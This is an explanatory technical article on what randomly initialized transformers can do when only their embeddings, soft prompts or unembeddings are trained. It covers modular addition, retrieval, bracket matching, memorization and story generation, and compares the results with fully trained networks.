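# What randomly initialized transformers can be made to do by optimizing only inputs or embeddings

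## The question, and the parts of a transformer it concerns

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits, brackets) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Almost all large language models are transformers. What a transformer computes depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, and ordinary training adjusts all of them. Researchers can also leave the weights alone and train only a few vectors that enter the network alongside the text, which takes less computation. They mostly apply this method to pretrained models, whose weights were trained on a large body of text. Some have tried it on random transformers, whose internal weights keep the random values they started with.

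When training only the vectors at a frozen model's input sharply raises its score on a task, the model may already have had the ability, or the vectors may have supplied it. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (Janusko, Kleinkop et al., 2026) reports such a rise in Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small open language model used to rate chatbot replies for bias on a five-point scale. At first, its ratings disagreed badly with those of human annotators. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was −0.762. The researchers then put 32 vectors in front of the input and trained only those on 9,615 human-rated replies. Alpha on unseen replies rose to 0.746.

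The untuned model had given mostly 1s and 2s, so the vectors may only have corrected its use of the rating scale. But with a larger model, Qwen 3.5 9B, agreement did not fall when the researchers deleted all the written rating instructions, so in that case the vectors conveyed the task well enough to replace them. Janusko and colleagues leave open whether the training added information or reorganized information the model already had.

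Other researchers are less hesitant. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) concludes that, for models like the one it tested, "the task is not to teach them, but to learn how to ask". The test was to find objects in aerial, industrial and medical images, with ten labeled images to learn from in each domain. One to three trained vectors, 7,168 numbers on average, brought a frozen model with 8 billion weights to an average precision of 14.2 out of 100, compared with 12.5 for the best automatic search over written prompts.

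### One token's path through the network

Following a single token through a transformer helps show what trained vectors can and cannot alter. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) uses a network small enough for this. It has two layers and a width of 1,024, so it represents each token as a vector of 1,024 numbers. One of the paper's tasks is to decide whether a string of brackets balances. In the input "(())?", the token to follow is the fifth, the question mark, because the network's answer comes from the last position.

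The embedding consists of two tables. One has a row of 1,024 numbers for each token in the vocabulary, the other a row for each position. The network adds the two rows that apply:

$$h_5 = E_{\text{token}}[\,?\,] + E_{\text{pos}}[5]$$

Without the position vector, the first and second opening brackets would enter the network as identical vectors.

Layer normalization comes next. It subtracts the mean of the 1,024 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then scales and shifts each one. Doubling the input vector therefore barely changes the output, which depends almost entirely on the vector's direction. This small network is patterned on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which applies normalization before each of the two main parts of a layer (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*).

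Attention is the part in which information moves between positions. Three weight matrices turn each normalized vector into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The network compares the question mark's query with the key at every position up to and including its own, and converts the results into shares that sum to 1:

$$\alpha_{5j} = \frac{\exp(q_5 \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{i \le 5} \exp(q_5 \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

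Here $d_k$ is the length of a key. The output is the average of the values, weighted by these shares. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own slices of the matrices, and a fourth matrix combines their outputs. The network adds the result to the question mark's vector, which then contains some information about the brackets before it.

The feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. It expands the normalized vector to 4,096 numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, contracts the result to 1,024 numbers and adds that to the running vector. The second layer repeats the whole procedure with its own weights. The final vector is then normalized and multiplied by the unembedding, a matrix with one row per output token. This gives each token a score, and the scores are converted to probabilities. If the network works, the token for "balanced" gets the highest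 probability.

The two layers hold 25,194,496 parameters, all of which stay at their initial values in a random transformer. About a third are in attention, and nearly all the rest are in the feed-forward networks.

### Random weights and freezing

Training ordinarily starts from random weights. By default, Hugging Face's *GPT-2* software draws them from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025), OpenAI's released code also uses 0.02, but uses 0.01 for the position table and sets the biases (constants that a layer adds) to zero. Matrices whose output is added back into the running vector get smaller values. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026), which rebuilds the smallest GPT-2 from random weights, divides these values by $\sqrt{2L}$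 for $L$ layers to keep the vector's variance stable as layers accumulate. In a two-layer model, this reduces their standard deviation from 0.02 to 0.01.

The figure of 0.02 is a convention. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports using it for every parameter of the OLMo 2 language models. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) instead gives 0.5 divided by the square root of the width. At width 1,024 that is about 0.016, so the two rules give similar values for networks of the size discussed here but diverge for much wider ones.

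Weights this small still affect attention. A normalized vector has entries of about 1 in size, so each entry of a query or key, a sum of 1,024 random products, has a standard deviation of about 0.02 × 32 = 0.64. The scaled comparison of a query with a key then varies by about 0.64², or 0.41. Differences of that size give some tokens slightly more attention than others, so on arbitrary inputs an untrained head comes fairly close to plain averaging. Trained inputs can instead point in whatever directions the random matrices amplify.

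Freezing means that the optimizer never updates a weight. Training otherwise goes on as usual: the network processes an example, a loss function measures the error, and the gradient (the calculation of how each number should change to reduce the error) runs backward through all the frozen layers until it reaches the numbers that may change. For embedding-only training, Zhong and Andreas write this as

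$$\min_{E,\,U} \sum -\log p(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n;\, E, F, U)$$

where $E$ is the embedding, $U$ the unembedding and $F$ everything between them. Full training minimizes the same sum over $F$ as well. Only the weights stay fixed in this arrangement. Change the input vectors and every query, key, value and hidden vector downstream can change too.

### What may still change, and at what price

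The trainable budget of an intervention is how many numbers it may optimize. The smallest intervention is a steering vector, a single vector $v$ added to the hidden vectors at one or more layers, so that each hidden vector $h$ becomes $h + v$. A related line of work, which includes *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), treats capabilities as shifts in a model's activations and tries to transfer them from one model to another.

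A soft prompt enters at the bottom of the network. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) places a short sequence of trained vectors before the embedded text, and the model processes both together, as if the vectors were extra words. The number of trained parameters is the number of vectors times the model's width. On the largest model tested, which had 11 billion weights, soft prompts matched full retraining on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. Since the vectors occupy their own positions, they influence the real tokens only through attention. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) traces that influence for a 256-vector prompt on a frozen 20-billion-parameter model. The prompt moved the model's predictions most of the way to those of a version trained by reinforcement learning, mainly through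 direct attention from the answer tokens to the prompt.

In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) train a prefix, which consists of the keys and values in every layer for a few extra positions before the text. In the 24-layer GPT-2 with width 1,024, each position has 24 keys and 24 values, or 49,152 numbers. Their prefix for turning data tables into sentences had about 250,000. Training the prefix directly was unstable, so they generated it with an auxiliary network that they discarded afterward. Training therefore adjusted more numbers than the finished prefix contains. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (Xu, Chen and Chen, 2026) also calls input-level soft prompts "prefixes", but those are trained only at the input and have fewer numbers per position.

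Embedding-only training replaces the tables at both ends, and its price depends on the vocabulary.

| What training may change | Numbers trained at width 1,024 |
|---|---|
| Steering vector at one layer | 1,024 |
| Soft prompt of 20 vectors | 20,480 |
| Prefix of 20 positions, 24 layers | 983,040 |
| Token embedding table, 4 tokens (the bracket task) | 4,096 |
| Token embedding table, 50,257 tokens (GPT-2) | 51,463,168 |

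An unembedding of the same vocabulary adds as many trained parameters as the embedding, unless the two share one table. Trained position vectors add to this total. In the bracket task, the position table accounts for 81,920 of the 90,112 trained parameters.

The four-token table has fewer trained parameters than the soft prompt, but it gives every token its own new vector, while a soft prompt is the same for every input. *INTACT* (2026), a paper on input-dependent alternatives, says that prompt tuning "learns one constant prefix per task". Prefixes and steering vectors are also constant across inputs. If an experimenter adds $v$ to the vectors for "3" and "7", the difference between them at that layer stays the same. Embedding-only training can move "3" and "7" independently, so it can arrange the ten digits in numerical order or in any other pattern that suits the frozen layers. The trained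 unembedding then maps each final vector to an answer.

### Elicited and taught abilities

An intervention elicits an ability if the frozen model already had it, and teaches the ability if its content came from training the intervention. For example, a soft prompt elicits an ability when it gets a model that can already write French to answer in French, but teaches one when it gets the model to recite an invented price list that appeared only in the prompt's training data. The bias ratings fall somewhere between these, since a model may have learned to recognize biased language in pretraining without having learned where one group of annotators draws the line between a 3 and a 4.

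Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, draw this distinction for fine-tuning, the further training of a model's weights. They note that a hidden ability and a missing one can start from the same score, so a test of behavior alone may not distinguish them. The difference matters for safety because people with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a hidden ability, whereas training a model to gain a missing one requires more resources.

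Their proposed measure counts the information that training extracts from the data. It records the loss on each example just before the model trains on it, then subtracts the finished model's average loss on new examples:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

Suppose a model starts at chance on yes-or-no questions, so its loss is one bit per question. If five examples are enough to make it answer perfectly, its total loss is 5 bits. If it stays at chance for 600 examples first, its total loss is 600 bits. A small total fits elicitation, while a large total fits teaching.

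The number of trainable parameters needed to produce a behavior is another clue. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes tests on Gemma 3 27B, a model known to tend to express distress. Updating 5% of the numbers in a small add-on to its weights produced that behavior about as strongly as updating all of them. Training the model to answer English questions in Greek, or to mention birds in nearly every sentence, required updating at least 25%.

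The random-weight control removes the pretraining to show how much training the intervention achieves when the model has learned nothing. The experimenter applies the same intervention, trained in the same way on the same data, to a model with the same architecture but freshly drawn random weights. Janusko and colleagues ran a different check, putting untrained vectors in front of a pretrained model to see whether training the vectors mattered.

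Without such a comparison, the only basis for inferring a prior ability from a gain is that the weights were frozen. The argument is that a few vectors perform no computation of their own, and every step from input to answer takes place in weights that the new training never changed, so the procedure that yields the right answers must have existed in those weights beforehand. Zhong and Andreas apply the same reasoning to networks that have seen no data. If embedding-only training succeeds, they write, "the randomly initialized model can already perform the target task", given a suitable encoding of inputs and outputs. In their experiments, it succeeded on tasks including arithmetic.

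## Arithmetic, retrieval and bracket matching with trained embeddings

Zhong and Andreas tested random transformers on four small tasks: modular addition, looking up an item in a list, adding long numbers, and checking whether brackets balance. Every input has exactly one right answer. Other researchers had already studied how ordinary trained networks handle such tasks, so the random networks could be compared with them.

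### The tasks and their data

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, in this case 199. So 150 + 100 gives 51. Each number from 0 to 198 is a single token, and nothing in the network initially encodes that 51 comes after 50. The researchers shuffled all 199² = 39,601 possible pairs, trained on 95% and tested on the remaining 5%, with the same split in every run.

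In the retrieval task, called needle-in-a-haystack, the network receives a list of marker-value pairs followed by one of the markers, and must output that marker's value. For example, the correct output for "a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b" is 2. A list has 1 to 30 pairs, and there are 127 possible values. The marker at the end is a different token from the same marker in the list. In this example, the first b is token 129 and the last is token 159, and nothing in an untrained network links the two.

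In the decimal addition task, the network adds two 10-digit numbers and writes the sum one digit at a time. The digits of every number are in reverse order, units first, so 39 + 71 = 110 becomes "9 3 + 1 7 =" followed by "0 1 1". In this order, each carry comes from digits the network has already added.

The fourth task is to decide whether a string of up to 60 brackets is balanced. Random strings are usually unbalanced in obvious ways, so the researchers generated two-thirds of the strings as balanced, then swapped or flipped a few brackets in many of them.

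Training on the last three tasks used new examples at every step, about 10 million in all. For modular addition, the same training pairs were repeated 5,000 times, so a network can do well in training by memorizing answers, which would hardly help it on the other tasks.

### Training and results

The model is the two-layer network of width 1,024 described above, with only the embeddings and the unembedding trained. Bracket matching has 90,112 trained parameters, most of them in the positional embeddings, and about 25.2 million frozen ones. Decimal addition has 104,448 trained parameters and retrieval has 626,688. For modular addition, Zhong and Andreas list 99,328 parameters in each of the two token tables, which is enough for only 97 tokens. With 199 tokens, each table needs 203,776, for a total of 412,672 including positions.

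The researchers compared these networks with fully trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a running memory. They repeated each experiment from ten random starting points. The table gives the median test accuracy, with network width in the column headings.

| Task | Random, 1,024 | Fully trained, 1,024 | LSTM, 1,024 | Random, 16 | Fully trained, 16 |
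|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Retrieval | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Decimal addition | 100.0% | 100.0% | 53.0% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Brackets | 100.0% | 92.3% | 100.0% | 87.3% | 100.0% |

The wide random transformer solves all the arithmetic, retrieval and bracket-matching tasks. It outperforms the fully trained transformer of the same width on bracket matching, though Zhong and Andreas attribute this to poorly chosen training settings for the fully trained model.

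They also take the LSTM's score of only 53% on decimal addition as a sign that the transformer's design matters. This is weak evidence, because the LSTM did almost perfectly on the other three tasks and all of its weights were trained. A random LSTM with trained embeddings would have been a closer comparison, but the paper doesn't include one.

At width 16, the random transformer fails at modular addition, while the fully trained one nearly solves it. Retrieval is hard for both at that width. Some of the low scores in the table also show less ability than they seem to. Picking a random value from the list would score about 13% on retrieval, because some lists are very short. On brackets, a network that always answered "unbalanced" could score as much as 83%, depending on how many strings stayed balanced after the swaps and flips.

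### How hard the tasks are

To check that the tasks were hard enough to be interesting, Zhong and Andreas built a transformer of width 512 that replaces attention with a running sum. Each position receives the total of everything up to that point and cannot weight one token more than another. This model scored 97.3% on bracket matching, 17.7% on retrieval and 26.4% on decimal addition.

Bracket matching hardly requires attention. If each opening bracket counts as +1 and each closing bracket as −1, a string balances when its running total never drops below zero and ends at zero. The string "())(" ends at zero but reaches −1 after the third bracket, so it fails. Once part of the network computes the running total, the rest only has to detect whether it breaks either condition. The random transformer's score of 100% on this task is therefore weak evidence that random networks contain anything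 elaborate.

Retrieval is a better test. If a network stored which values were in the list but not which marker each one followed, it would get its highest accuracy, about 17%, by always outputting the most frequent value. The running-sum model's accuracy was about the same.

Later results are similar for retrieval but suggest that decimal addition is easier. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) uses versions of the same tasks, some of them harder. In one of its models, every attention head mixes positions in a fixed random pattern that doesn't depend on the tokens, and the other weights are trained. This model scored 100% on both kinds of addition, 96% on brackets (the same as a fully trained transformer) and 11% on retrieval.

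A plain running sum fails at decimal addition, but the task does not require attention that depends on the tokens. With many heads, fixed attention patterns give the feed-forward layers many different mixtures of positions, and accuracy on this task rose with the number of heads.

Dong and colleagues also trained a model in which only the query and key matrices were random and frozen. Its attention could still depend on the tokens, and it scored 97% on retrieval. Random matrices are evidently good enough for matching one token with another if training can change their input vectors.

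### Which tables have to be trained

Zhong and Andreas then trained only some of the tables and left the others at their random starting values.

| Task | Unembedding only | Input embeddings only | Token embedding and unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, training pairs | 47.9% | 68.3% | 100.0% |
| Modular addition, held-out pairs | 0.4% | 1.2% | 100.0% |
| Retrieval | 17.7% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
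| Decimal addition | 27.3% | 100.0% | 48.5% |
| Brackets | 92.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Training the unembedding alone solves none of the tasks, since the unembedding can only take weighted sums of the numbers the random network produces. In modular addition, it fits nearly half of the training pairs but does no better than chance on new pairs, about 1 in 199.

The middle column is the most relevant to what a gain on a frozen model shows, because this version of the experiment leaves the unembedding unchanged, as soft prompts, prefixes and steering vectors do. In a random network, the direction that represents "balanced" or the digit 7 is arbitrary, and the trained inputs have to move the final vector toward it through two layers of frozen random weights. They do so on three of the four tasks, so training the inputs alone can produce a perfect score even when every other weight is random. This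 result does not automatically extend to soft prompts, because they cannot give each token its own vector.

Modular addition is the exception in that column. With trained inputs, the network gets 68.3% of the training pairs right (about 25,700) but only 1.2% of held-out pairs, so it has mostly memorized. A likely reason is that there are 199 possible answers, each with a random row in the unembedding. Known methods for modular addition rely on a regular arrangement of output vectors, in which neighboring answers have neighboring vectors, and random rows lack this. Bracket matching has only two possible answers, and decimal addition has only eleven, counting the end marker. In retrieval, the answer is already in the input, and training can choose each value's input vector so that copying it to the output gives the right answer.

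The last column shows what trained position vectors contribute. With random position vectors, the network can still solve bracket matching using 8,192 trained numbers, less than a tenth of the original number. Accuracy on decimal addition falls to 48.5%, presumably because the network must line up matching digits of the two numbers, and only the position vectors encode each digit's place.

### One retrieval, step by step

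In the list "a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b", the network has to find the earlier b and output the value that follows it, 2. Attention does this in two steps.

Write $h_i$ for the normalized vector at position $i$. The first layer compares positions $i$ and $j$ with the score

$$s_{ij} = \frac{h_i^\top M h_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad M = W_Q^\top W_K$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the frozen query and key matrices. Training cannot change $M$, but it can change the vectors on either side. If $h_i$ points in the same direction as $M h_j$, the score is high, whatever random numbers $M$ contains. In a space of 1,024 dimensions there is a lot of room to arrange many such matches without having them interfere with one another.

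In the first layer, each value attends to the marker before it. The fourth position, which holds the value 2, attends to the third, which holds b. Attention adds a transformed copy of b to the vector at the fourth position, so this vector now contains information about both 2 and b.

In the second layer, the b at the end of the input attends to the fourth position, because the key there now includes a trace of the first b. The network copies information from that position to the end of the sequence, and the unembedding converts it into the token 2.

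Zhong and Andreas plotted the attention of a random transformer with trained embeddings and saw a pattern that resembles an induction head, a pair of attention steps that finds an earlier occurrence of a token and copies what followed it. Fully trained transformers often develop induction heads.

The frozen weights provide a way to compare vectors and move information between positions, but they contain nothing that links token 159 to token 129. The pairings come entirely from the training data. Training has to place the vector for 159 so that the second layer's query matrix aligns it with what the first layer computes from 129, and it has to do the same for every other marker.

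### Numbers in a circle

Zhong and Andreas found that the number embeddings trained for modular addition form a circle when projected onto two of the embedding table's main directions. Fully trained networks often arrange numbers this way too.

A clock face shows why a circle is useful. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Adding the angles gives 420 degrees, which is the same as 60, the position of 2. The remainder takes care of itself. A network can do the same with 199 numbers by representing each number $a$ as

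$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{199}$$

where $k$ is a whole number that sets how far apart on the circle consecutive numbers lie.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described two ways in which trained networks might use such circles. In the Clock method, the network multiplies the coordinates of the two inputs to get the sum of their angles. In the Pizza method, it averages the two vectors and works out the answer from the direction of their midpoint. The scores for a possible answer $c$ are then

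$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos \tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

Both scores are highest when $c$ is the right answer, but the Pizza score also depends on how far apart the two inputs are. If the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the center and has no direction. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings.

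Two measurements help distinguish Pizza from Clock. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the score responds to small changes in the two input numbers' vectors. It is close to 1 for Pizza and lower for Clock. Distance irrelevance measures how little the score for the right answer depends on the difference between the inputs. It is low for Pizza and high for Clock.

| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
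|---|---|---|
| Typical Clock network | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Typical Pizza network | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Random transformer with trained embeddings | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Zhong and Andreas call the random transformer's solution Clock-like. The second measurement supports this description, but the first, symmetricity, is closer to the Pizza network's. Zhong and colleagues had earlier suggested using high symmetricity to rule out the Clock method.

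The distinction has since become less clear. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of networks of each kind and found that the supposed Clock and Pizza networks arrange their internal activity in nearly the same shapes. Neither measurement always separated them. So although the circles in the random transformer are easy to see, the two measurements give little evidence of which method it uses.

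### How much of the solution an encoding can hold

Zhong and Andreas conclude that the random network already computes each task, up to a choice of encoding. They argue that an embedding table gives each token a fixed vector, regardless of the other tokens. In an addition problem, the vector for 150 is the same whether the other number is 3 or 100, so the table cannot contain the sum. The frozen layers must compute anything that depends on both numbers.

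But those layers may have to do very little. Similarly, sliding the two strips of a slide rule past each other only adds lengths. The device adds numbers if the strips have centimeter marks and multiplies them if the marks are logarithmic. It would be odd to say that the blank strips could already multiply and only needed the right marks, since most of what makes multiplication work is in the marks.

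Modular addition is similar. Once the numbers are on a circle, the average of two of them is

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos \tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\left(\cos \tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin \tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

This vector lies along the angle $w(a+b)/2$, or directly opposite it, which is half the angle of the answer. After averaging, only the angle needs to be doubled, and an untrained attention head already does something close to plain averaging. Zhong and colleagues show that absolute values are enough for the doubling, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. A random feed-forward layer does not compute exactly that, but it applies 4,096 different nonlinear functions to its inputs, and the trained unembedding can combine the results. The random transformer may not use this method, but the method requires the frozen layers only to average and to apply nonlinear functions.

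Experiments on ordinary networks also suggest that learning arithmetic depends heavily on how the numbers are encoded. *Let Me Grok for You* (Xu, Ni et al., 2025) trained a feed-forward network on addition modulo 113 with several kinds of number vectors. When each number had an unrelated vector, the network memorized the training pairs long before it could add new ones, but with vectors of sines and cosines it got new pairs right as soon as it had learned the training pairs. Embeddings learned for one task can also help with another. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), frozen embeddings from a network that had learned $a + b$ helped new networks learn sums such as $2a + b$ sooner. Both studies also trained the other layers, so neither shows what an encoding can achieve by itself.

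Zhong and Andreas worked out by hand how a small transformer could do decimal addition. In their method, to write the $i$th digit of the sum, the network adds the first $i$ digits of each number, scaled so that the $i$th digit is in the units place, and subtracts the digits of the sum it has already written, scaled the same way. The last digit of the result is the $i$th digit of the sum. For the tens digit of 39 + 71, this gives 3.9 + 7.1 − 0.0 = 11, so the digit is 1. This includes the carry without a separate step to compute it.

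In this construction, the scaling by powers of ten comes from the position vectors, which embedding-only training adjusts. No one has shown that the random transformer adds in this way, but the example shows how much of an arithmetic procedure can fit into the embeddings. It also suggests a limit, because the network gets trained vectors only for positions that occur in training. Zhong and Andreas tested it only on 10-digit numbers, so its perfect score is not evidence that it could add 20-digit ones.

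*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) goes even further, proving that a prompt alone can make a fully random transformer reproduce a kernel estimator, which predicts an answer by averaging known examples, with more weight on the closest ones. The random weights contain no examples, so all the information about the task has to come from the prompt.

The width of the frozen layers still matters a great deal. At width 16, the fully trained network scored 97.2% on modular addition, while the random one scored 1.3%. Vectors of 16 numbers have enough room for the three circles, which take up only six dimensions. The random network seems to have too few random operations for the embeddings to use. A wide network has many more, and training can look for vectors that use the helpful ones and avoid the rest.

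In Dong and colleagues' tests of random transformers on decimal addition, accuracy fell from 100% with 2 layers to 23.5% with 8 and 22.9% with 16. They attribute the drop to a loss of information, as the vectors for different tokens become more alike with each random layer they pass through. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), a frozen random transformer with six layers also had limited success. It only partly learned copying and addition, and did worse than six frozen layers from Gemma 4 31B, a pretrained language model.

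Modular addition and retrieval were partly elicited and partly taught. The frozen layers could average, compare and copy before training. The circular arrangement of the numbers and the links between matching markers came from the training data, and without them the network could neither add nor look anything up. Calling the whole ability "already there" treats this learned structure as a mere change of notation. That view is easier to defend for brackets, which can be encoded as simply as +1 and −1, than for modular addition, where training had to find an arrangement of 199 numbers that makes averaging useful.

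## Where trained embeddings run out: memorizing, writing stories and copying wider networks

Zhong and Andreas also tested random transformers on three harder tasks: memorizing a table of random numbers, writing children's stories and imitating another random transformer. On all three, training only the embeddings and the unembedding worked much worse than training the whole network. These results help explain the perfect scores on arithmetic, retrieval and bracket balancing.

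### A table with no pattern

In the memorization task, as in modular addition, the network receives two numbers and outputs a third, but here no rule connects them. Zhong and Andreas drew the answer at random from 512 values for each of the 512 × 512 = 262,144 possible pairs. Each answer takes log₂ 512 = 9 bits to store, so the whole table contains about 2.36 million bits. No pairs were held out, because a network cannot work out a random answer it has never seen. Both networks have two layers and a width of 128, and both were trained for 21,000 passes through the table, by which point their accuracy had leveled off.

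| Network | Accuracy | Bits memorized | Trained numbers | Bits per trained number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 80.54% | 1,900,177 | 659,584 | 2.88 |
| Random | 4.53% | 106,876 | 262,784 | 0.41 |

Part of the gap arises because the random network has fewer trainable parameters. To hold the whole table, it would have to store about 9 bits in each one. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, measured only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter in their larger tests of fully trained networks, and cite earlier estimates of about 2 and 3.6. The random network therefore could not have memorized the whole table, but at 2.88 bits per trained parameter it would have memorized about 32% of it instead of 4.5%.

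Even 4.5% is well above chance. Guessing would score 0.2%, and always giving the most common answer for the first number in the pair would score about 1%. The random network got nearly 11,900 pairs right. Its frozen weights were random and could not have contained these answers, so the network must have learned them through the training of its embeddings and unembedding.

Zhong and Andreas tested memorization only at width 128, and wider networks may store more bits per trained number. In the modular-addition run that trained only the input embeddings, a random network of width 1,024 memorized about 25,700 pairs without learning the rule. That is roughly 0.9 bits per trained number.

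### Storing facts and reading them out

Embeddings can hold many facts when a trained layer processes them. Basareh and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object, in the same form as "Paris, capital of, France". For 49,920 facts, the narrowest network that could memorize them all had a width of about 19. About 99% of its parameters were in the embedding table and only 4,617 were elsewhere, yet it stored 2.18 bits per parameter, five times as many as the random transformer.

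In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for what the few other parameters do. In their networks, a subject's embedding is roughly a sum of vectors, one for each fact about that subject, and the feed-forward layer selects the one needed to answer the question. To test this, they drew a new set of random facts after training, calculated new subject embeddings to match, and left the feed-forward layer unchanged. The network then answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly with no further training. The layer had learned a general way to select part of an embedding, and the facts themselves were in the embeddings.

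A random feed-forward layer has not learned to select anything, so training can only search for embeddings that the layer happens to read out correctly. This may be why the random transformer stores so little.

The table itself is also hard, because each number appears in 512 pairs. Basareh and colleagues usually had three facts per subject, and Ravfogel and colleagues had at most 16. When Basareh and colleagues kept the total at 9,216 facts but raised the number per subject from 1 to 64, the width that a fully trained network needed rose from 6 to about 46.

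### Children's stories

For language, Zhong and Andreas used TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Eldan and Li (2023) had used it to show that fully trained models with fewer than 10 million parameters can write fluent, consistent stories.

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the actual next token. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, a network that rated all of them equally likely would have a loss of 9.21. The best fully trained network reached 1.35, about as uncertain as an even choice among 4 tokens. A random transformer of width 512 reached 2.64, about as uncertain as an even choice among 14.

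A fully trained transformer of width 32 did about as well as the random one, with about 0.7 million trained parameters instead of 10 million. Nearly all of the 0.7 million are also in the embeddings and unembedding, since two layers of width 32 contain only about 25,000 parameters. Training the layers made up for embeddings one-sixteenth as wide.

Zhong and Andreas gave a fully trained transformer and a random one the opening of a story about a boy named Max, who has built a tall tower of blocks. In the fully trained network's continuation, a little sister wants to play with the blocks and cries when Max refuses to share. One of the random transformer's continuations starts sensibly with "Max's tower fell down and landed on his floor." This is followed by sentences about Max being sad, with occasional errors such as "Max are very bad". The text is mostly grammatical and stays on the subject,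 but the events hardly connect.

Some of this may not require the random layers. Each layer adds its output to the running vector, so a token's embedding also reaches the unembedding directly, and the trained tables could use this path to learn which words tend to follow which. An untrained attention head roughly averages over earlier tokens, which could keep the story about Max and the tower. Testing a network with no layers between the two tables would show how much the random layers contribute, but Zhong and Andreas do not report such a test.

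Chang and Bergen (2025) found in *Bigram Subnetworks* that untrained transformers contain subnetworks whose predictions closely follow word-pair frequencies, particularly when the researchers insert embeddings and unembeddings from a trained model. But their method also learns which random weights to keep and which to set to zero, so it changes much more than the embeddings.

### Copying another random network

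The random table and the stories differ from the easier tasks in many ways, so it is hard to tell which differences made them harder. In their third experiment, Zhong and Andreas varied the width of the computation that the random transformer had to reproduce.

They built target transformers with three layers, two attention heads and widths from 4 to 128. The targets were themselves random, with larger weights than usual so that their outputs would vary more from one input to the next. The researchers then trained the embeddings and unembedding of a second random transformer to give the same output probabilities as the target on random sequences of 40 tokens:

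$$\min_{E,\,U}\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde{p}(\cdot \mid x)\ \|\ p(\cdot \mid x;\, E, F, U)\big)\right]$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the target's distribution over the next token and $p$ is the imitator's. The KL divergence is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more.

The error rose sharply as the target's width went from 12 to 16 to 32. Random transformers did only as well as fully trained ones that were shallower (one layer instead of three), much narrower (128 instead of 512), or both. The targets' outputs were about equally uncertain at every width, so uncertainty does not explain why the wider targets were harder to copy. A random network several hundred dimensions wide evidently reproduces a computation that uses only 32 dimensions poorly.

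### Subspace selection

Zhong and Andreas attribute these results to what they call subspace selection. They argue that training the embeddings confines the network's activity to a few directions in which the frozen layers already compute what the task requires, so it cannot solve tasks that need many directions at once.

To look for this, they ran the networks on random inputs and collected the hidden vectors after the embedding and after each layer. They then calculated how much of the variation among these vectors lay along the ten directions that varied most, called principal components:

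$$\text{explained variance} = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_{10}}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}$$

where $d$ is the width and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$th direction. They repeated the calculation with the ten most variable single entries of the vectors, or neurons. To see the difference, imagine vectors of two numbers that all lie on a diagonal line. One direction accounts for all of their variance, but each number alone accounts for only half.

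The table gives the figures after the last layer. The final column shows how much of the variance any ten directions would account for if it were spread equally across all directions.

| Task (width) | Random, 10 directions | Fully trained, 10 directions | Random, 10 neurons | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition (1,024) | 44.7% | 13.8% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Decimal addition (1,024) | 63.5% | 87.3% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
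| Retrieval (1,024) | 21.5% | 47.7% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Brackets (1,024) | 80.9% | 98.2% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Memorization (128) | 24.7% | 23.4% | 9.7% | 7.8% |
| Stories (512) | 31.7% | 17.6% | 2.9% | 2.0% |

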